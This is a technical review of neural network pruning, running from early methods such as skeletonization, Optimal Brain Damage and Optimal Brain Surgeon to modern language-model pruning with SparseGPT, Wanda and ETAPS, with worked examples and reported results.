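Skeletonization can also remove inputs, by putting gates on them. In all 100 runs, it found the two features needed to tell eastbound from westbound toy trains. But input gates have the same problem as other gates, which is that their derivatives shrink as the network improves.

The derivative of the output avoids this problem. Engelbrecht, Cloete and Zurada (1995), in *Determining the Significance of Input Parameters using Sensitivity Analysis*, used sensitivity to decide which inputs a network needs. A pruning procedure of this kind puts the inputs on a common scale, averages the size of each output's derivative with respect to each input over the training data, removes the input with the lowest result and retrains. With several outputs, keeping an input that matters to any one of them is safer than averaging over them all.

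One way to choose a cut-off is to rank the slopes and find the largest ratio between neighbours. In Pizarroso and colleagues' simulation, the largest root mean square slope was four times the second, but the second was sixteen times the third, so this method would remove the third input. The example network's two slopes are too similar to justify removing either input.

Removing one input at a time is best. If two inputs carry the same information and share the weight between them, retraining after one is removed can shift its weight to the other, which then has a much higher slope. The removed input's average value times its weights should also be added to the biases of the hidden units, or the deletion will shift all their sums.

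### Scoring connections before training

In 2018, Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, moved the gates from units to connections and pruned before training. They started with random weights, passed a single batch of about 100 training examples through the network, and gave connection j the score

|∂E/∂cⱼ| = |wⱼ ∂E/∂wⱼ|,

where cⱼ is its gate. They divided all scores by their total, kept the highest-scoring connections and trained only those. Before training, the gradients are still large, so the scores don't vanish. But they measure how strongly a connection affects the error of a network that has learned nothing yet.

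Lee and colleagues stressed that their method, unlike skeletonization, uses the absolute value of the derivative. A large derivative of either sign means that the connection affects the error, and training can still change its weight. Ranking by the signed derivative would first remove connections that happen to make an untrained network worse.

A network with 267,000 weights misclassified 1.7% of handwritten digits when trained with all its weights, 1.6% after SNIP removed 95% of them, and 2.4% after SNIP removed 98%. An image classifier with 15 million weights had an error rate of 8.26% with all its weights and 8.00% with 3% of them.

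To show that the surviving connections were relevant to the task, they scored the connections on images of a single digit and plotted which pixels kept the most connections. The plots resembled the digit. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gradient of a first-layer weight is proportional to the pixel's value. If background pixels have the value 0, all their connections score 0, so the plot will show a digit regardless of the rest of the network.

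Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, tested the choice of connections more directly. They removed as many connections from each layer as SNIP did, but shuffled which ones. Accuracy after training was the same or better, so SNIP's scores were useful only for deciding how much to prune in each layer. SNIP did better than random pruning but worse than training the network first and then deleting the smallest weights. Shuffling reduced accuracy when applied to that method.

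Pruning by these scores can even remove the wrong amount from each layer. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) studied the signed score w × ∂E/∂w in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*. Apart from its sign, this is the skeletonization score for a single connection. They considered networks with activation functions such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For each hidden unit in such a network, the scores of the incoming weights and the bias add up to the same total as the scores of the outgoing weights.

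In a network without biases, every fully connected layer therefore has the same total score, so a layer with 100 times as many weights as another has an average score 100 times lower. SNIP's absolute scores approximately follow this pattern, so heavy pruning in one step can delete the largest layer and leave the network untrainable. Tanaka and colleagues proved that using only positive scores and recalculating them as pruning proceeds can avoid this. Their method needs no training data, and matched or outperformed SNIP in tests on 12 combinations of network and dataset.

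### Taylor pruning of image filters

Deleting scattered weights makes a network smaller but not necessarily faster, because ordinary hardware works on complete blocks of numbers. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, therefore removed whole filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that a convolutional network moves across an image, and its outputs at all positions form a feature map. They put a gate on each map and scored it, again using the first term of the Taylor expansion. For each example, they multiplied every entry of the map by the derivative of the error with respect to that entry, averaged the products over the map, and took the absolute value. They then averaged these values over the examples.

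Taking the absolute value before averaging over examples keeps the score from vanishing. If the derivative of the error with respect to the gate is 0.3 on one image and −0.3 on another, the average derivative is 0, but the average absolute value is 0.3. At a minimum of the error, the signed derivatives average to zero, but they still vary between examples. If they are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. The score is still zero if the network fits every example perfectly, but large classifiers rarely do.

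To test the score, they removed each of the 4,224 feature maps of the image classifier VGG-16 in turn, after retraining it to identify bird species, and ranked the maps by the actual change in error. They then compared this ranking with those from cheaper criteria, using a rank correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement:

| Criterion | VGG-16, birds | AlexNet, general images |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor score | 0.14 | 0.11 |
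| Taylor score, rescaled within each layer | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Size of the weights | 0.34 | 0.67 |

The raw Taylor score is nearly useless for comparing feature maps in different layers. Rescaling made it the best criterion for the bird network, but on AlexNet, an older classifier, even weight size worked better.

The paper also reports pruning the bird network, without retraining, by the actual change in error from deleting each map. Removing the maps with the smallest absolute change preserved more accuracy than removing those whose deletion lowered the error most. Deletions that each lower the error separately can raise it when combined, which is another reason to ignore the sign of the change.

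Pruning a version of AlexNet retrained on flowers to 41% of its feature maps roughly doubled its speed and lowered its accuracy only from 80.1% to 79.8%. The training between deletions accounts for part of this result. On the general image collection, when the network was also trained between deletions, pruning by the Taylor score beat random deletion by at most four percentage points for the same amount of computation.

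### Gradients in language models

SNIP and Taylor pruning were designed for networks that are small by current standards. The same first-order estimate is still used for language models, where its main drawback is memory. *TriSP* (2026) notes that it requires storing a gradient for every weight, and describes a workaround called LoRAPrune, which trains small additional matrices alongside the fixed weights and estimates importance from the gradients of those matrices. This makes it possible to prune a model with 65 billion weights on a single graphics processor. According to *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026), computing and storing gradients still takes a lot of processing and memory despite such improvements.

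Whether the estimates are worth this cost is in dispute. Jamshidi and Shvets (2026), in *PALS*, removed half the weights of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. They used gradients only to decide how much to prune in each layer, between 45% and 55%. Within a layer, they removed the weights with the lowest product of weight size and average input activity, a criterion called Wanda. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text:

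| How the pruning was divided among layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No pruning | 5.33 |
| By the largest activations | 10.96 |
| Equally | 12.92 |
| At random | 24.37 |
| By first-order Taylor scores | 38.61 |
| By gradient size | 47.32 |

They offer two tentative explanations, both familiar from skeletonization. A layer may have small gradients because it has finished learning, and removing half the weights is far too large a change for a derivative to predict.

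A third possible explanation is a sign error. The paper's text describes pruning important layers less, but its printed formula adds a layer's importance to the share of weights to remove, which would prune important layers more. If the program follows the formula, gradients may have done worse than random because they identified the important layers correctly. The gradient results also come from single runs, so they need repeating before anyone concludes that gradients are useless here.

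Other recent work favours gradients. *Wanda++* (2025) calculates gradients separately within each block of layers and adds them to Wanda's criterion. With a brief adjustment of the remaining weights, this gave better results than Wanda on several LLaMA models and took 10 minutes for a model with 7 billion weights. *Train Large, Deploy Compact* (2025) argues that gradients of the overall error are more robust than activations for choosing which columns of a weight matrix to remove, because they better reflect how parts of the model depend on one another.

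*GradMAP* (2026) ranks whole layers for removal by gradient size. It supports this ranking with an upper bound on the first-order change in error. The bound equals the layer's score times a constant, but the constant differs from layer to layer, so a layer with a lower score can have a higher bound. The bound also relies on the assumption behind Mozer and Smolensky's gates, that a slope measured with the layer in place predicts the effect of removing it.

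## Removing connections by second derivatives

First-order estimates vanish at a minimum of the error. In 1989, Le Cun and colleagues avoided this problem with a pruning method based on the curvature of the error, which they offered as an alternative to magnitude pruning.

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero and usually retrains the network afterwards. It needs neither data nor derivatives, and it is a reasonable first strategy because a small weight has a small effect, other things being equal. They seldom are, because a weight's effect also depends on the size of its input. A weight of 0.1 on an input that reaches 1,000 can contribute more than a weight of 10 on an input that never exceeds 1.

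### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun, Denker and Solla called their method Optimal Brain Damage (OBD). It shortens the Taylor expansion of the error with three approximations:

- The extremal approximation assumes that training has reached a minimum, so the first-order term disappears.
- The diagonal approximation assumes that the effect of deleting several weights is the sum of their separate effects. This removes every second-order term that involves two different weights.
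- The quadratic approximation ignores the terms with third and higher powers.

What remains is δE = ½ Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ δwᵢ², where Hᵢᵢ is the second derivative of the error with respect to weight i. Deleting weight i changes it by −wᵢ, so its saliency is

Sᵢ = ½ Hᵢᵢ wᵢ²,

half the curvature times the squared weight. Magnitude pruning would give the same ranking if every weight had the same curvature.

The diagonal second derivatives cost about as much to compute as the gradient. For a single training case, the second derivative for the weight from unit i to unit j is hᵢ² ∂²E/∂sⱼ², where hᵢ is the output of unit i and sⱼ is the weighted sum that unit j receives. A backward pass supplies the remaining factor:

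∂²E/∂sⱼ² = f′(sⱼ)² Σₖ wₖⱼ² ∂²E/∂sₖ² + f″(sⱼ) ∂E/∂hⱼ,

where k runs over the units that j feeds. Ordinary back-propagation multiplies by weights and slopes, and this version multiplies by their squares and adds a term for the bend in the activation function. In the three-unit chain from the first section, the hidden unit's slope is 0.786 and its outgoing weight is 2, so the first term is 0.786² × 2² = 2.474. The second term adds 0.837, which gives the 3.311 used there. Leaving out the second term is a common simplification, and it guarantees that no curvature comes out negative.

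The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a reasonable network architecture.
2. Train the network until it reaches a reasonable solution.
3. Compute the second derivative Hᵢᵢ for each parameter.
4. Compute the saliencies ½ Hᵢᵢ wᵢ².
5. Sort the parameters by saliency and delete some of those with the lowest values, by setting them to 0 and keeping them there.
6. Return to step 2.

### The digit network

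Le Cun and colleagues tested OBD on a network that read handwritten and printed digits. It had about 100,000 connections but only 2,578 free parameters, because many connections shared a weight. Deleting parameters in order of saliency raised the training error much less than deleting them in order of size. Random deletion raised the error so much that its curve would not fit on the same graph.

The sum of the saliencies predicted the actual rise in error well for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. After that, the predictions were too low. The interactions that the diagonal approximation ignores became more important as more parameters were deleted, and the later deletions involved larger weights, for which a quadratic is a poor approximation.

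Retraining allowed more parameters to be deleted, keeping the error on both the training and test data almost the same until about 1,500 parameters, or 60%, were gone. The saliencies therefore remained useful for choosing which parameters to delete long after they had stopped predicting how much the error would increase.

The team also used saliencies to redesign a network by hand. They plotted the saliencies in an earlier digit network with 10,000 parameters and were surprised to find that several large groups of parameters were expendable, so they removed the entire second-to-last layer, which halved the number of parameters. The squared error rose tenfold on the training data and by 50% on the test data, but the network misclassified fewer test digits than before.

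This deletion substantially increased the training error, which the method uses to judge deletions. It still succeeded because the designers cared about correct classifications, which squared error measures only indirectly. Changes of this kind reduced the network by a factor of four, and automatic deletion then more than halved what remained.

### Saliencies in the example network

The example network, y = tanh(2a + b) − tanh(2a − b), is at an exact minimum if its own outputs serve as the correct answers. The first-order relevance of its hidden units was zero for this reason. The second-order saliencies are not. The table gives them for the mean squared error over the nine points, and the values are the same for both hidden units:

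| Weight | Size | OBD saliency | Actual rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From b to a hidden unit | 1 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| From a hidden unit to y | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| From a to a hidden unit | 2 | 0.16 | 0.73 |

Magnitude pruning treats the weights from b and the weights to the output alike, although deleting a weight to the output raises the error five times as much. OBD picks the right weight to delete first. Its estimate for the output weights is exact because the output is linear in them, which makes the squared error quadratic.

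The estimate for the weights from a is less than a quarter of the true value. When a is 1 or −1, most of the hidden units' sums lie on the flat part of the tanh curve, where small changes to a weight have little effect. But deleting the weight moves the sums far from that part of the curve.

### Optimal Brain Surgeon

The diagonal approximation ignores the possibility that other weights could compensate for a deleted one. Hassibi and Stork reported in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992) that the off-diagonal second derivatives were large in every problem they had examined. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS), uses the whole Hessian to find the weight whose deletion increases the error least after all the other weights are optimally adjusted.

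Suppose weight q is to go. The changes δw must satisfy δw_q = −w_q and otherwise make ½ δwᵀHδw as small as possible. The standard technique for such a problem adds the condition to the quantity being minimised, with an unknown multiplier λ:

½ δwᵀ H δw + λ (δw_q + w_q).

Setting the derivative with respect to δw to zero gives Hδw = −λe_q, where e_q is a list of zeros with a 1 in position q. So δw = −λH⁻¹e_q. The condition δw_q = −w_q then fixes λ at w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq, and the results are

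δw = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q and L_q = ½ w_q² / [H⁻¹]_qq.

The first formula gives the correction to every weight, and the second gives the new saliency, which is the OBD saliency with H_qq replaced by 1/[H⁻¹]_qq. The new term is the curvature along weight q when the other weights adjust to minimize the error, and it is never larger than H_qq.

An example with three weights shows how much the methods can differ. Let the weights be (1, 0.8, 0.9), at a minimum of a quadratic error with the Hessian

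| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Weight 2 | 1.8 | 4 | 0 |
| Weight 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The diagonal entries of its inverse are 5.263, 1.316 and 1.25, which gives these saliencies:

| Weight | Value | OBD saliency | OBS saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.280 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.324 | 0.324 |

Magnitude pruning deletes weight 2, the smallest, which raises the error by 1.28. OBD deletes weight 3, which raises the error by 0.324. OBS deletes weight 1, the largest of the three, and moves weight 2 from 0.8 to 1.25, which raises the error by 0.095.

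The correction is easy to interpret if these are the weights of a unit that just adds up its weighted inputs. The Hessian then contains the average products of the inputs. If the inputs average zero, then inputs 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, and the best estimate of input 1 from input 2 is 0.45 times input 2. When OBS deletes weight 1, it adds 0.45 to weight 2, which replaces input 1 with this estimate. The remaining error comes from the part of input 1 that cannot be predicted from input 2.

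The diagonal approximation also fails when several weights are deleted together. For weights 1 and 2, OBD predicts a rise of 0.5 + 1.28 = 1.78, but the true rise is 3.22. If weight 2 were −0.8, the true rise would be only 0.34, because the two contributions would largely cancel.

Hassibi and Stork point out that, for a quadratic error, OBS does at least as well as OBD, and OBD at least as well as magnitude pruning. This holds for a single deletion without retraining. Full retraining after the deletion would reduce the rise in error to the OBS saliency of the deleted weight. The rise would then be 0.243 for magnitude pruning but still 0.324 for OBD, since adjusting the other weights cannot compensate for deleting weight 3. A better estimate of the immediate rise in error can therefore lead to a worse network after retraining.

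### Computing the inverse in one pass

Inverting a large matrix is slow, but Hassibi and Stork found a way to build up the inverse case by case. When a network fits its training data well, its Hessian is close to an average of products of first derivatives:

H ≈ (1/P) Σₘ XₘXₘᵀ,

where P is the number of cases and Xₘ lists the derivatives of the output with respect to every weight for case m. Each case adds one product to the sum, and a standard formula gives the effect of such an addition on the inverse. Writing Bₘ for the inverse after m cases,

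Bₘ = Bₘ₋₁ − (Bₘ₋₁Xₘ XₘᵀBₘ₋₁) / (P + XₘᵀBₘ₋₁Xₘ).

One pass through the data gives the whole inverse of H. The calculation starts from B₀ = I/α, where I is the identity matrix and α is between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴. This amounts to adding α to every diagonal entry of H.

Without α, H may have no inverse. In the example network, opposite points such as (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give derivatives that differ only in sign, and (0, 0) gives only zeros. The nine points therefore give at most four independent lists of derivatives for six weights, too few for H to have an inverse. Adding α solves this and also penalises large corrections, for which the quadratic approximation would be unreliable.

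### XOR, NETtalk and a test against retraining

Hassibi and Stork first compared the three methods on XOR, the task of switching the output on if exactly one of two inputs is on. Their network had two hidden units and nine weights, counting biases, and had learned the task perfectly. Magnitude pruning would have deleted the output unit's bias, and OBD would have deleted a weight from an input to a hidden unit. Neither pruned network could solve XOR, even after retraining. OBS deleted a hidden unit's bias and corrected the other eight weights, and the network solved the task without retraining.

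When training started from other random weights, magnitude pruning and OBD sometimes removed the right weight, while OBS did so every time. XOR is a hard test because a network this small needs almost all of its weights. In a larger network, removing the wrong weight is easier to repair.

NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce written English, has a more practical task. Hassibi and Stork trained a version with 5,546 weights, pruned it to 2,438, retrained it and pruned it again to 1,560. Its error on test data fell 11%, from 5,259 to 4,701. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's original NETtalk had 18,000 weights, but pruning accounts only for the reduction from 5,546 to 1,560.

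These tests did not show whether OBS also beats OBD when the network is retrained after every OBD deletion, as OBD requires. Hassibi, Stork and colleagues tested this in *Optimal Brain Surgeon* in 1993, using a network of 64 weights that had to separate two overlapping categories of random points. They retrained the network for 60 rounds after each OBD deletion but did not retrain it after OBS deletions.

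For the first few deletions, OBD had slightly lower training error, because the network had not quite reached a minimum and retraining brought it closer. OBS then had lower training error until it had removed about 24 weights, when its error rose sharply. On test data, the error under OBS fell steadily until 22 weights had been removed, while the error under OBD fluctuated erratically and rose on average.

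A network for controlling the voltage in a photocopier gave a similar result. It had 65 weights and an error of 0.0124. After pruning to 34 weights, the error was 0.012 with OBS and 0.023 with OBD.

Hassibi and colleagues concluded that retraining lets a network fit the noise in its training data again, which undoes the benefit of having fewer weights. That is plausible, but the experiments changed both the choice of weights and the use of retraining. Running OBS with retraining would have separated their effects. The best stopping point on the test data can also be identified only in hindsight, so an analyst would need another set of data to find it.

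### Large steps, unfinished training and enormous tables

Both methods use an approximation meant for small changes to predict the effect of a deletion, which may be a large change. Reed and Marks tested OBD's predictions on a network with ten inputs, three hidden units and ten outputs, trained to reproduce patterns in which a single input is on. They deleted weights one at a time and compared each rise in error with the weight's saliency.

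Before pruning, low saliencies predicted the damage from removing weights reasonably well. After some pruning they predicted it less well, even with the network retrained and the saliencies recalculated. Removing some weights with low saliencies then did far more damage than removing others with higher ones. The digit network and the 64-weight network show the same pattern. Second-order estimates are reliable for finding weights that can be removed with little damage, but become less reliable as fewer of those weights remain.

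The assumption that training has reached a minimum is often false too. The three-unit chain is far from its minimum, and OBD would give its first weight a saliency of ½ × 3.311 × 0.5² = 0.41, less than half the actual rise in error of 0.96. Reed and Marks consider this a minor problem because one can add the gradient term back, which for the chain gives the earlier second-order estimate of 0.87. Away from a minimum, though, some curvatures may also be negative, so that deleting a weight appears to lower the error.

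The size of the Hessian was the most serious obstacle for OBS. Reed and Marks calculate that the Hessian of a network with 671 weights has about 450,000 entries. The language model LLaMA-2-7B has about 6.5 billion prunable weights, so its Hessian would have about 4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Hassibi and colleagues tried to save space by keeping only the five directions in which the error curves least. On the MONK's problems, three small logic tasks, this version needed 1.7 to 2.8 times as many weights as full OBS.

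Magnitude pruning has none of these problems, and it became the usual choice for large networks. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) reports that Han and colleagues used it in 2015 to compress the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG-16 by factors of nine and thirteen without loss of accuracy. *Effective Model Pruning* (2025) cites a 2019 comparison by Gale and colleagues in which magnitude pruning remained competitive with other criteria when it followed a careful schedule. These results depended on retraining, which takes a great deal of computation for a language model with billions of weights.

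### Pruning one layer at a time

*Learning to Prune Deep Neural Networks via Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon* (2017) avoided the enormous Hessian of the whole network's error by applying second derivatives to each layer separately. It tried to keep each layer's output unchanged, and proved a bound on how much the layers' errors could affect the final prediction.

Let W be a layer's weight matrix, with a row for each unit in the layer, and let X hold the inputs that reach the layer when the model processes some sample data. The task is to find a matrix Ŵ with enough zeros that makes

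‖WX − ŴX‖²,

the squared change in the layer's output before the activation function, as small as possible. Frantar, Singh and Alistarh (2022), in *Optimal Brain Compression*, explain why OBS suits this task so well. The output is a straight-line function of the weights, so the squared error is exactly quadratic and no deletion is too large for the formula. The unpruned weights give an error of exactly 0, so they are at a minimum however well or badly the model was trained.

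The Hessian is also smaller, because weights in different rows do not interact and every row has the same Hessian, 2XXᵀ. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 units, the full Hessian for all 16.8 million weights would have about 280 trillion entries, while the shared one has 16.8 million.

After each deletion, OBS needs a new inverse for the remaining weights. Frantar and colleagues obtain it by removing one row and one column from the old inverse, which is much faster than inverting again. They could prune ResNet-50, a medium-sized image classifier, in a little over an hour on one graphics processor.

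The drawback is that each layer is now adjusted to reproduce its old output, whether or not the rest of the model depends on it. Small errors can also accumulate from layer to layer, and the single-layer formula does not account for this.

### SparseGPT

Even this version is too slow for the largest language models. Once different rows have lost different weights, each row needs an inverse of its own. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, avoided this by handling the columns of the matrix in a fixed order:

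1. Run 128 passages of ordinary web text through the model, and compute the inverse of XXᵀ for the layer, with a small constant added to the diagonal.
2. Take the first 128 columns. Score each weight by its squared value divided by the matching diagonal entry of the inverse, as in OBS, and mark the lowest-scoring weights for deletion.
3. Go through these columns from left to right. In each row where the current weight is marked, set it to zero and correct the weights to its right.
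4. Apply the accumulated corrections to the remaining columns, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next 128.

Since a correction only affects weights further to the right, all rows can use the same sequence of inverses. This reduces computation by a factor roughly equal to the layer's width, and pruning a model with 175 billion weights takes about four hours on one graphics processor. However, a weight deleted late in the sequence has few others left to compensate for it.

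Su and Wang (2026), in *ROSE*, therefore change the order in which weights are removed. They estimate how much error pruning each column will cause and start with the columns that would cause the most, while many weights remain to correct for it. This improved on SparseGPT for several models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

Wanda, which multiplies a weight's size by its input's activity, is close to OBD. It measures activity as the length of the vector of values the input takes over the sample text. The square of that length is the input's diagonal entry in XXᵀ, so within a row Wanda ranks the weights exactly as OBD would for the layer's squared error. In the three-weight example, Wanda would also delete weight 3. Like OBD without retraining, it leaves the surviving weights unchanged.

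### How much of a language model can go

Frantar and Alistarh deleted half the weights in the linear layers of OPT, a family of language models, without any retraining. The table gives the perplexity before and after:

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude pruning | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 27.66 | 193 | 36.85 |
| OPT-2.7B | 12.47 | 265 | 13.48 |
| OPT-13B | 10.13 | about 12,000 | 11.17 |
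| OPT-175B | 8.35 | about 43,000 | 8.21 |

SparseGPT did less damage to larger models, and the largest, OPT-175B, even improved slightly on this dataset. Magnitude pruning ruined that model's performance. Magnitude pruning could remove only 10% of OPT-175B's weights before performance dropped noticeably, while SparseGPT could remove 60%.

*A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (Wagner, Roux and colleagues, 2025) links such failures to outlier features, a few layer inputs with values far larger than the rest. A small weight on one of these inputs can be essential, like weight 2 in the three-weight example, which has the smallest value but the largest curvature.

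Magnitude pruning does less damage to Llama 2 13B. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) reports that removing half the model's weights raises its perplexity from 4.57 to 6.37 with magnitude pruning, 5.47 with Wanda and 5.34 with SparseGPT. OPT-13B is about the same size, so the outcome depends heavily on the model family.

The gap is wider at higher sparsity, the share of weights removed. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) measured how much of its ability a LLaMA-3.1 model retained at 60% sparsity. The total was 35.5 with magnitude pruning, 64.6 with Wanda and 71.4 with SparseGPT. The last two used sample text with a lot of mathematics. The choice of sample text made more difference to SparseGPT than to Wanda, probably because SparseGPT uses the text for its corrections as well as its scores, so an unsuitable sample can harm both.

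Accounting for the inputs when pruning also preserves more of a model's internal features. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many separate features, to compare models before and after pruning. In Gemma 2 at 30% sparsity, 79% of the original features had a match after pruning with Wanda, but only 21% did after magnitude pruning.

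The choice of which weights to remove matters less if the remaining ones are adjusted afterwards. Wagner and colleagues pruned models, then adjusted the surviving weights of one block of layers at a time until the block reproduced its original output. For LLaMA-3-8B pruned to 50% sparsity with Wanda, this took 1.4 hours and lowered the perplexity from 9.14 to 7.68. The difference between simple and sophisticated criteria after this adjustment was smaller in larger models. Adjusting single matrices, as SparseGPT does, usually worked less well than adjusting whole blocks, though the difference was negligible for a model with 72 billion weights.

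Beyond about 60% sparsity, pruning in one step breaks down whatever the criterion. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, measured perplexity for LLaMA-2-7B, which starts at 5.47:

| Method | 70% removed | 80% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | about 50,000 | about 110,000 | about 48,000 |
| Wanda | 77.1 | 2,226 | 6,477 |
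| SparseGPT | 27.8 | 119 | 1,369 |
| ELSA | 12.4 | 18.0 | 28.0 |
| ETAPS | 11.0 | 14.2 | 21.0 |

ELSA trains the weights to reduce the model's overall error while forcing most of them to zero. ETAPS, which Randrianantenaina and colleagues propose, deletes weights in 32 stages and trains about 1% of them between stages. ELSA and ETAPS also use 32,768 passages of text, while Wanda and SparseGPT use only 128, so the comparison is unequal. ETAPS took 1.66 hours on one graphics processor and SparseGPT took less than four minutes.

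A perplexity of 21 is still far above 5.47. On seven sets of multiple-choice questions, the unpruned model averaged 60.2%, and the model that ETAPS had pruned by 90% averaged 38.8%. Magnitude pruning left a useless model that averaged 32.8%, close to what guessing would give. At 70% sparsity, the ETAPS model averaged 49.2%. These are single runs, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

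ETAPS scores a weight by its size times the average absolute gradient, a first-order measure that uses no second derivatives. Like the Taylor score for image filters, it takes absolute values before averaging. At 90% sparsity, one-step magnitude pruning gave a perplexity of about 48,000. Following the same gradual procedure as ETAPS but scoring weights only by size gave 32.6, and ETAPS gave 21.0. Retraining between stages therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and the better score accounts for the rest.

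## What a pruned network shows about how the task is done

Pruning can change how a network does a task without reducing its accuracy, so a pruned network does not necessarily explain how the original worked. If it still performs well, it may still indicate which parts of the original mattered, and Mozer and Smolensky designed skeletonization partly for this purpose. They suggested that someone who wants to understand a network may prefer a simple one that is right in 95% of cases to a complex one that is always right.

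### Toy trains with two minimal descriptions

In Mozer and Smolensky's train problem, a network must classify toy trains as eastbound or westbound from seven input features. Either of two simple, equivalent rules is enough. The first is that eastbound trains are those with both a long car and a triangular load, and the second is that they are those with an open car or white wheels. Six of the seven features are partly correlated with direction, and the trained network used nearly all of them.

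Skeletonization then reduced the seven inputs to two. In all 100 runs, the remaining inputs were one of the two pairs sufficient for the task. Seven inputs form 21 possible pairs, so random deletion would succeed in 2/21, or 9.5%, of runs. Other trimming procedures that Mozer and Smolensky tried succeeded in 50% to 90% of runs.

This result is very useful for finding a small set of sufficient inputs, but less useful for explaining the original network. The two pairs have no feature in common. Someone who saw only one pruned network might conclude that the length of the car matters and the colour of the wheels doesn't, while another run would support the opposite conclusion. Neither pair describes the network before pruning, because retraining after each deletion produced a network that needed only the remaining inputs.

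### Four weights and a missing clause

Hassibi and Stork made a stronger claim about the MONK's problems, in which a network classifies imaginary robots by six attributes, such as body shape and jacket colour. They compared networks pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon with the best networks from an earlier competition, whose training had already penalised large weights:

| Problem | Weights before | Weights after | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
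|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONK 1 | 58 | 14 | 100% | 100% |
| MONK 2 | 39 | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| MONK 3 | 39 | 4 | 93.4% | 97.2% |

Pruning did not change the network's accuracy. Hassibi and Stork wrote that the pruned network was simple enough that one could recover the logical rules that generated the data, and that this might answer the complaint that networks are unintelligible. They named a method for recovering the rules but did not use it.

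For MONK 3, the recovered rule would probably have been wrong about how the data arose, even if it described the network correctly. A robot belongs to the class if its jacket is green and it holds a sword, or if its jacket isn't blue and its body isn't octagonal. The test data contain all 432 possible robots. A rule with only the second clause misclassifies the 12 robots that have a green jacket, a sword and an octagonal body, so it is right for 420 of 432, or 97.2%. The network got the same score, which suggests that it never learned the clause about swords. Its training data included some deliberately mislabelled robots, which made a rare exception hard to distinguish from noise.

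### From a pruned network to if-then rules

In *NeuroRule*, Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995) trained a network with a penalty on large weights, pruned it and extracted rules from what remained.

Their pruning criterion is a worst-case version of the derivative methods. Let w be a weight from an input to a hidden tanh unit, and v a weight from that unit to a logistic output. The inputs are 0 or 1 and the slope of tanh is at most 1, so deleting w changes the hidden unit's output by at most |w|. The slope of the logistic curve is at most ¼, so the final output changes by at most |vw|/4. If |vw| ≤ 4η for every output, no output changes by more than η, so a correctly classified case stays correct if η is small enough. This guarantee holds for only one deletion, but the procedure makes several before it retrains the network.

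After pruning, the extraction has four steps:

1. Sort each hidden unit's outputs over the training data into a few clusters, and replace every output with its cluster's average. If the network becomes too inaccurate, use narrower clusters.
2. Feed every combination of these averages to the output units, and write rules that say which combinations lead to which class.
3. For each hidden value in these rules, find the inputs that produce it.
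4. Substitute the input conditions into the rules, and drop any that no case can meet.

One test used an artificial database that described each person by nine attributes. Group A consisted of people under 40 who earned 50,000 to 100,000, people aged 40 to 59 who earned 75,000 to 125,000, and people aged 60 or over who earned 25,000 to 75,000. Lu and colleagues converted the attributes into 86 yes-or-no inputs, such as whether the salary was at least 100,000. The network had four hidden units. They counted 386 connections, although a fully connected network of this size would have 356. Pruning left 17 connections, three hidden units and seven inputs.

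Two hidden units had three clusters and one had two, which made 18 combinations, and five of these led to Group A. One condition for Group A was that hidden unit 2 gave 0 and hidden unit 3 gave −1. Hidden unit 2 gave 0 only for people under 40 with a salary below 100,000. Hidden unit 3 gave −1 for anyone without a commission, among others. Together these gave the first of four rules for Group A:

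| Age | Salary | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | Below 100,000 | None |
| Under 40 | 50,000 to 100,000 | Any |
| 40 to 60 | Below 125,000 | None |
| 60 or over | At least 25,000 | Some |

The rules select the same people as the original definition, although the definition doesn't mention commissions, because people in this database receive a commission only if they earn less than 75,000. C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, produced 18 rules for the same task, and its accuracy on test data was 96%, compared with 100% for the pruned network.

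The commission is another case where two descriptions, the extracted rules and the original definition, fit the data equally well. A 65-year-old who earned 80,000 and received a commission would belong to Group A under the extracted rules but not under the original definition. The data contain no such person, so accuracy can't show which description is right.

Pruning made rule extraction possible because a hidden unit with five yes-or-no inputs can receive only 32 patterns, which a program can list, while a unit with 86 such inputs could receive about 8 × 10²⁵. But Lu and colleagues kept pruning as long as training accuracy stayed above 90%, so the network their rules describe sometimes performs worse than the one they first trained. On test data from eight tasks, the pruned networks did better than C4.5 on three, worse on four and equally well on one. Setiono and Liu (1995), in *Understanding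 Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, therefore claim only that such rules are comparable with those of decision trees.

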